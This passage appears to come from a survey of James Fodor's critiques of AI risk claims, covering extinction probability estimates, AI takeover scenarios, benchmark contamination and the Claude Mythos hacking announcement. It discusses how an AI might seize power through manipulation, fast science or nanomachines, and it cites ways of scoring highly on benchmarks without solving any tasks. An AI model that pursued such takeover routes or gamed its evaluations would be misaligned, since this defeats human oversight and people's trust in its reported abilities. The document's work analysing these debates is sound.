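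For AI, Fodor multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Shah posted his own figures in reply:

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| People develop AGI within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
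| All four | 0.05% | about 1.2% |

Fodor's total is 200 times lower than Ord's because his figures give AGI, once it exists, a much smaller chance of leading to catastrophe. Shah and another commenter noted that Ord, like Fodor, gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within the century. Ord's total of 10% therefore implies about a one in five chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe, while Fodor's figures imply one in a thousand.

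Much of the review's discussion of AI is nevertheless about when AGI will arrive. Fodor noted that one survey gave very different results depending on its wording. Researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when asked about every occupation, they put the date at 2138. He also thought deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was too limited to produce AGI without major new ideas, because it needed huge datasets and generalised poorly beyond the task it had learned.

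Shah replied that AI had already overcome several of the obstacles Fodor had described in real-world tasks, and predicted that within five years AI would work well on tasks with no clear measure of success. In March 2023 he added a note saying that ChatGPT had shown this. The claim that deep learning is confined to single tasks is also outdated now that general-purpose language models exist.

On the second step, Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. He says Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan mainly took over existing organisations by persuading and manipulating people, and that an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the same loyalty or fear. Shah answered that people managed their social lives through laptop screens during the COVID-19 pandemic, so an AI could too. He added that if the decisive ability is something other than intelligence, future AI might become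 superhuman at that as well.

Fodor's doubts about an AI's motives were better received. He wrote that Ord assumes an AI that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough or follow habits. Shah agreed with this criticism of Ord, but thought that AI research was by default aiming to build systems that maximise a fixed objective. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, did not accept this default as a guide to what AI would be like, and was more worried about the goals an AI might pick up during training. Ngo broadly sided with Shah against Fodor, but also wrote that nobody had published a satisfactory case that AGI would be dangerous.

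Fodor also thought that computer simulations of whole human brains would probably arrive before other forms of AGI, and that people could raise them to share human values much as they raise children. Language models have made this order of events look much less likely, which weakens one of his reasons for giving the third step a probability of only 10%.

Fodor and Shah disagree most about the last step. Fodor thinks an AI's goals could change after it took power, so its rule might not stay harmful. Shah thought that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity had less than a 1% chance of changing its goals later. Replacing only Fodor's estimate for this step with Shah's raises Fodor's total from 0.05% to 0.5%. Because the total is the product of several low guesses, it is also sensitive to changes in each one. Raising each of Fodor's three 10% estimates to 30% would multiply his total by 27,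 to 1.35%.

Both calculations cover only scenarios with a single AI, leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Shah preferred a version in which many AI systems cooperate to take power, which raised his estimate to about 8%, close to Ord's.

The estimate for pandemics is far lower still. Fodor multiplied five steps:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 0.0002%

The 1% is the chance that a disease that could cause human extinction is biologically possible. If humanity could recover from about 7,000 survivors, such a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. The deadliest infectious disease he knew of that spreads easily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those infected. The other figures are the chances that someone could create the disease within a century, that someone would produce and release it, that public health measures would fail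 in all major countries, and that treatments and vaccines would come too late.

Fodor shows that human extinction is much harder to cause than a terrible pandemic. His 1% estimate for the first step is still a guess, and natural diseases are a weak guide to what engineered ones could do. He also criticised Ord's account of experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ord mentioned the virus's estimated 60% death rate in people but left out that none of the ferrets infected through the air died during the study.

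### Could an AI take over?

In August 2022 Fodor returned to the question of how an AI would gain power, in a critique of three recent forum articles by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This time he gave no probabilities and set aside whether an AI would want to take over. In 2018 he had called Bostrom's loose use of "intelligence" fatal to the argument, but in 2022 he listed the three writers' different descriptions of advanced AI in an appendix and wrote that the precise details were not vital for his purpose.

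Fodor kept his earlier practical objections and developed them further. Takeover scenarios often assume that AI would greatly speed up science. He noted that the number of academic articles published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. He inferred that data, equipment and institutions limit science at least as much as the number of clever researchers does.

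Weapons also take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production. Yudkowsky had described an AI that orders proteins online and tricks someone into mixing them, which starts the production of deadly nanomachines. Fodor replied that nobody has the scientific knowledge to design such machines, and that an AI would need years of laboratory work to acquire it.

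The most detailed reply came from a commenter who strongly disagreed but accepted that the subject was understudied. The commenter argued that intelligence can partly replace experiments, because a better scientist tests better hypotheses and wastes less time. The commenter added that an AI could choose among many possible technologies and would need only one for which careful thought could replace most of the testing. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanomachines to take between one day and five years.

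Neither side had a way to measure how far reasoning can replace experiment. Fodor's examples show how long such projects take people, which is weak evidence of how long they would take a much more capable designer. The commenter did not identify a technology that would need so little testing. At the slow end of the commenter's range, the two positions are not far apart, and a five-year takeover would give people some time to notice and respond.

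Fodor's third doubt was whether an AI could manipulate people. As in the review of *The Precipice*, he argued that powerful leaders rely on personal presence, and he now also asked where an AI would learn social skills. The same commenter answered that developers would probably train such systems on the whole internet and on conversations with millions of people. Chatbots have since developed in roughly this way, so this part of the objection is now much weaker. It is less clear whether fluent conversation alone could win lasting loyalty from large numbers of people.

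Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) resembles Fodor's 2018 argument about intelligence. Grace points out that "goal-directed" may also change its meaning partway through the standard case for AI risk. Economic pressure may favour AI that pursues goals in some sense, but this might not be the sense in which an AI would try to control the universe.

A later forum essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lends some support to Fodor's 2022 critique. It finds that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on assuming that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to seek power is much more complicated.

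## Criticism of claims about language models, 2023 to 2026

Fodor's earlier critiques concerned hypothetical AI systems. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, he could argue about real systems, and his main question became whether language models would lead to human-level AI. He also began to make claims that could be checked against later events.

### GPT-4 and the limits of scale

Fodor first set out his view for general readers in Rationale's *The impact and implications of large language models*, dated 25 May 2023. Nine days later he posted a longer version on the EA Forum, where he wrote that he wanted his predictions on record so he could be held to them.

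His first argument was that transformers such as GPT-4 learn statistical associations between words without forming the structured concepts that people have. He disliked the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's invented facts, because the same process produces its true and false sentences. He thought invention was therefore built into the method and would be hard to remove. He expected compositionality, the subject of his own research, to remain a weakness for the same reason. Early attempts to make LLMs carry out tasks by themselves often got stuck in loops. He thought a truly general system would need many parts besides an LLM, and decades more research.

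The second argument was about money. Fodor put the cost of training GPT-2 (2019) at $100,000, GPT-3 (2020) at $10 million and GPT-4 (2023) at $100 million. He then assumed that costs would grow tenfold every two years:

cost in year t = $100 million × 10^((t − 2023)/2)

This gives $1 billion in 2025, $10 billion in 2027 and about $32 billion in 2028, which is more than his estimate of Microsoft's entire research and development spending. He also cited a forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2024 or 2025. Companies could still improve their models in other ways, but he wrote that progress would "almost certainly" slow significantly. According to the Rationale article, LLMs might exceed human abilities in a wide range of tasks in 30 or 50 years, but almost certainly not within five or ten.

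One forum commenter doubted that unreliability would hold language models back for long, and guessed that existing models could be made to work at least 99.9% of the time when nobody was trying to trick them.

Fodor saw OpenAI's 2025 release of GPT-5 as evidence that the slowdown was arriving. Others had pointed out that GPT-5 was a new product, not a much larger model. Fodor replied, in a comment on the page *All of James Fodor's Comments + Replies*, that OpenAI had tried to build something much bigger and failed, despite two years and enormous investment. A reader responded that OpenAI had better models it had not released, and that the computing power for a much larger one was not yet available. The release fits either explanation, so on its own it is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

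He also presented these arguments in an evening talk at North Melbourne Library, listed on Humanitix as *Cognition, Agency & Generalisation in LLMs*. The advertised topics were hallucination, adversarial attacks, compositionality and how LLM reasoning differs from human reasoning. The listing refers to a "November event" but gives no year or host. The year was most likely 2023 or 2024, and the host may have been AI Safety Melbourne, a community group that has met at the same library.

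### What benchmark scores measure

In *Line Goes Up?*, written in February, Fodor (2025) argues that a language model's benchmark scores reveal little about how well it will do at anything else. By 2025, rising benchmark scores were the usual reply to criticism of claims about language models. The paper draws on his professional knowledge of testing and language more directly than any of his earlier writing on AI.

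One problem is contamination. Developers train LLMs on so much public text that benchmark questions and answers often end up in it, and the models are large enough to memorise them. Even a model that has not seen the answers can learn the typical patterns of a test. Fodor compares this to coaching people for an IQ test, which raises their scores but makes the scores less useful for predicting anything else. In one study he cites, training models on practice questions for certain benchmarks doubled their scores on those benchmarks but lowered them on some others.

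The other problem is validity, or whether a test measures what its makers intend. Psychologists have spent decades checking whether their tests predict performance elsewhere, but few benchmark developers do this. A task that requires intelligence in a person may not require it in a machine, as chess programs have long shown, though many developers assume it does. Fodor found a warning sign in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts beat non-experts by a factor of four on the hardest questions and by a factor of two on the easier ones, but LLMs scored about the same on both. He infers that LLMs answer differently from people and may rely on shortcuts. The first inference is reasonable, but a method that differs from people's could still be a good one.

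His strongest evidence comes from studies that altered a problem in ways that should make little difference to someone who understands it:

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newly generated physics questions instead of public ones | GPT-4 | Accuracy of 26% instead of 65% |
| New names and numbers in arithmetic problems | Several LLMs | Down 1 to 9 percentage points |
| Irrelevant information in arithmetic problems | Several LLMs | Down by up to 65 points |
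| The same | o1-preview | Down 17 points |
| Irrelevant rules and reordered premises in a logic problem | GPT-4 | About 40% instead of over 95% |

A study of BERT, a much smaller and older model, suggests how this can happen. Researchers trained it on logic problems until it could solve almost all new problems generated in the same way. They then tested it on problems chosen from the same space by a slightly different procedure. People could see no difference between the two sets, but BERT's accuracy on the second set fell close to chance. It had learned accidental patterns in the first set instead of the logic. Fodor argues that any large collection of problems contains such patterns, and that today's bigger models can exploit ones too complex for people to notice.

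These results are good evidence that a model can score highly even when its ability is fragile. They are weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because nearly all of them concern GPT-4 and earlier models. The newest model in the table, o1-preview, was also far less easily distracted than the worst of the others.

o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that developers train to work through problems step by step before answering. Fodor acknowledged that these models were too new for anyone to have evaluated them properly, but he doubted that they had solved the problem. As he understood them, they imitate steps of reasoning from their training data and pick the most plausible, so nothing ensures that they learn the structure of a problem.

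He also questioned whether the written reasoning steps matter much. In one experiment on older models, researchers inserted a mistake early in the reasoning, and on seven of eight tasks the models still gave the same answer more than 60% of the time. In another, step-by-step training raised a Llama model's arithmetic score from 79% to 95%, but replacing the steps with meaningless filler still gave 94%. A forum reader asked why models then do better when they reason longer. Fodor answered that this was still an open question and that the extra computation might partly explain it.

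Fodor was sceptical of results in mathematics for similar reasons. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fodor objected that a model could score well by clever guessing because the answers are numbers, and that OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark and held some of the solutions. A written proof would be a better test, because a reader or a computer can check every step. Even then, success in mathematics, where computers can check the work, would not show that the same models are reliable in fields where nobody can check it.

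### AGI by 2030

In May 2025 Fodor applied his argument about benchmarks to the belief, by then common in effective altruism, that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. His main target was the article *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon do so much research that technology would advance far faster than it does now.

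Their case starts from a comparison of growth rates. They estimate that the research capacity of AI grows 25-fold a year, combining increases in computing power with more efficient algorithms, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, so the ratio is

2,400 / 4 = 600

which they describe as "more than 500x." Fodor objects that the two sides of the comparison count different things. The figure for AI includes every improvement in hardware and software, whereas the figure for people counts only heads, although human researchers also get better computers and tools each year.

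He is right about this, but the correction changes less than he suggests. If better tools made each researcher 10% more productive every year, human research capacity would grow by 14.4% a year (1.04 × 1.10 = 1.144). The ratio would fall from 600 to about 167, so AI would still be growing much faster. One commenter added that extra computing power can immediately run more copies of an AI researcher, while training another human takes many years.

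Whether the 25-fold growth can last matters much more. At that rate, AI research that started at a millionth of the human total would catch up in a little over four years. Fodor doubted that the growth would last, because the parts of the estimate depend on each other. If algorithms stop improving, companies will have less reason to pay for more computers. He also pointed out that new technologies often improve quickly and then level off, and saw early signs of this in OpenAI's decision to withdraw its expensive GPT-4.5 model from its service for developers.

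MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected models to surpass the best human researchers within five years in "basically every important cognitive domain." Fodor complained that they supported this almost entirely with benchmark results. He wrote that, "as a cognitive science researcher," he found their analysis "incredibly simplistic." He referred readers to Wikipedia's list of human cognitive abilities and judged that LLMs could do few of them reliably, but admitted that this impression was not convincing evidence either. His expertise lends weight to his complaint that nobody had validated the benchmarks, but adds little to his informal judgment of what LLMs can do.

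One of the two authors replied and agreed with much of the post. The author accepted that benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to real work, and thought that very short timelines looked less likely than they had six months or a year earlier. GPT-4.5 had seemed disappointing to the author too, but later gains could come from elsewhere, for example from letting models compute for longer before they answer. An example in the reply explains why a powerful tool may speed up research only a little. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

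1 / (0.8 + 0.2/1000) ≈ 1.25

The author still thought that the growth trends deserved more weight than Fodor gave them, since they had held while computing power increased many millions of times. The author also denied in the reply that the article predicts AGI by 2030, if AGI means AI that no human can beat at any cognitive skill. This is hard to reconcile with the five-year claim that Fodor quoted. The disagreement seems narrower than either text implies. The author considered it plausible that AI would greatly accelerate research at some point, and Fodor saw no good evidence that this was near.

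Fodor wrote that he knew of no case in which an LLM had significantly accelerated any part of science. The only machine learning system he credited with a significant research task was AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and is not an LLM. He acknowledged that this might change within a few years.

Later evidence on everyday research partly supports Fodor. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported that it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast if they used the time for more of the same work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. This fits Fodor's 2022 argument that experiments, equipment and institutions limit science as much as thinking does. However,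 the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, which may be wrong.

In the 2025 post, Fodor repeated his forecast that LLMs would take decades to have their full effect on the economy. He cited a Danish study of 11 occupations in which the effect of LLMs on pay and working hours was below 1%. The study covers an early stage of adoption, so it cannot settle what will happen over decades. Scientists, at least, have adopted AI much faster than he expected workers in general to. In a later comment, he wrote that popular timelines were now so short that one side would have to turn out wrong by about 2030.

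### Claude Mythos and the charge of hype

Fodor posted *Against Credulous AI Hype* (Fodor, 2026) on the EA Forum on 19 April, and it was still his newest post there in mid-June 2026. The AI company Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model it said was too good at hacking to release to the public. Fodor argued that effective altruists were repeating such announcements as fact when they should treat them as advertising to customers and investors.

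His main example was the podcaster Rob Wiblin's summary of the announcement. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's previous model could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack only 1% of the time, while Mythos could do it 72% of the time. Fodor noted that, according to Anthropic's own account of the test, the models had attacked an imitation of Firefox that lacked some critical defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

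This is the most effective passage in the post. A reader of the summary would have badly overestimated the danger to people using an up-to-date browser. But the 4.4% does not show that Mythos was only slightly better than its predecessor, because the earlier model scored just 1% even with the two easy bugs included.

Fodor added that an "independent analysis" had found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller models. A commenter objected that the analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells its own bug-finding system and benefits if Mythos seems unremarkable. AISLE had also given the models only selected pieces of code, which is much easier than searching a whole program, and had not reported how often they raised false alarms. The commenter concluded that Fodor scrutinised the case for rapid progress more rigorously than the case against it, which is a fair criticism in this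 example.

Later evidence in the comments was more favorable to Fodor's position. AISLE's system and Mythos both examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE's system found five security flaws serious enough for the public register of vulnerabilities, and Mythos, which went second, found one. curl's lead developer wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. AISLE's founder then reported six more registered flaws that Mythos had missed, though he has an interest in the comparison. The internet company Cloudflare also tried Mythos and found that other leading models caught many of the same bugs, but that Mythos could combine several minor ones into a single serious attack.

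Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Fodor was therefore right that the announcement had led people to overstate part of the advance. He also accepted that Mythos was an improvement, but his post gives little sense of how much better it was at attacks.

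His remarks on Anthropic's motives are more speculative. He suggested that the company might be building excitement for a model that was not ready for release, before selling shares to the public. The same commenter found it odd marketing for a company to call its product extremely dangerous and publish its own training errors. Fodor also called Wiblin's estimate that Mythos could bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year "pure marketing". Another commenter pointed out that the estimate was based on Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. One more rise like that would take it to $100 billion. The projection may well be too optimistic, but Wiblin had given reasons for it.

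The post updates the argument about benchmarks in *Line Goes Up?* with newer cases. In one study, models beat people on questions about X-rays without seeing any X-rays. Another study found ways to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving any tasks. Mythos did noticeably worse on the 20% of questions that Anthropic thought it was least likely to have memorised. This may be a sign of memorisation, but those questions could also be harder.

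The commenter replied that few people in the movement still relied on raw scores, and asked what evidence would convince Fodor that the excitement was justified. The commenter added that researchers had confidently announced fundamental limits of LLMs for years without a great track record. Fodor does not say in the post what would change his mind, which is odd because in 2023 he had wanted to make his predictions accountable.

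It contains one sentence that comes close to a prediction. Fodor suspected that developers might eventually build models able to perform "any task with known solutions" without this leading to a superintelligence takeover. This was a considerable concession, because in 2023 he had thought LLMs would need decades of research and many added components to become general. It also made the important distinction one between problems with known solutions and problems that nobody has solved yet. Fodor did not say that models would never solve the second kind, so the distinction offers little reassurance about what would follow if they did.
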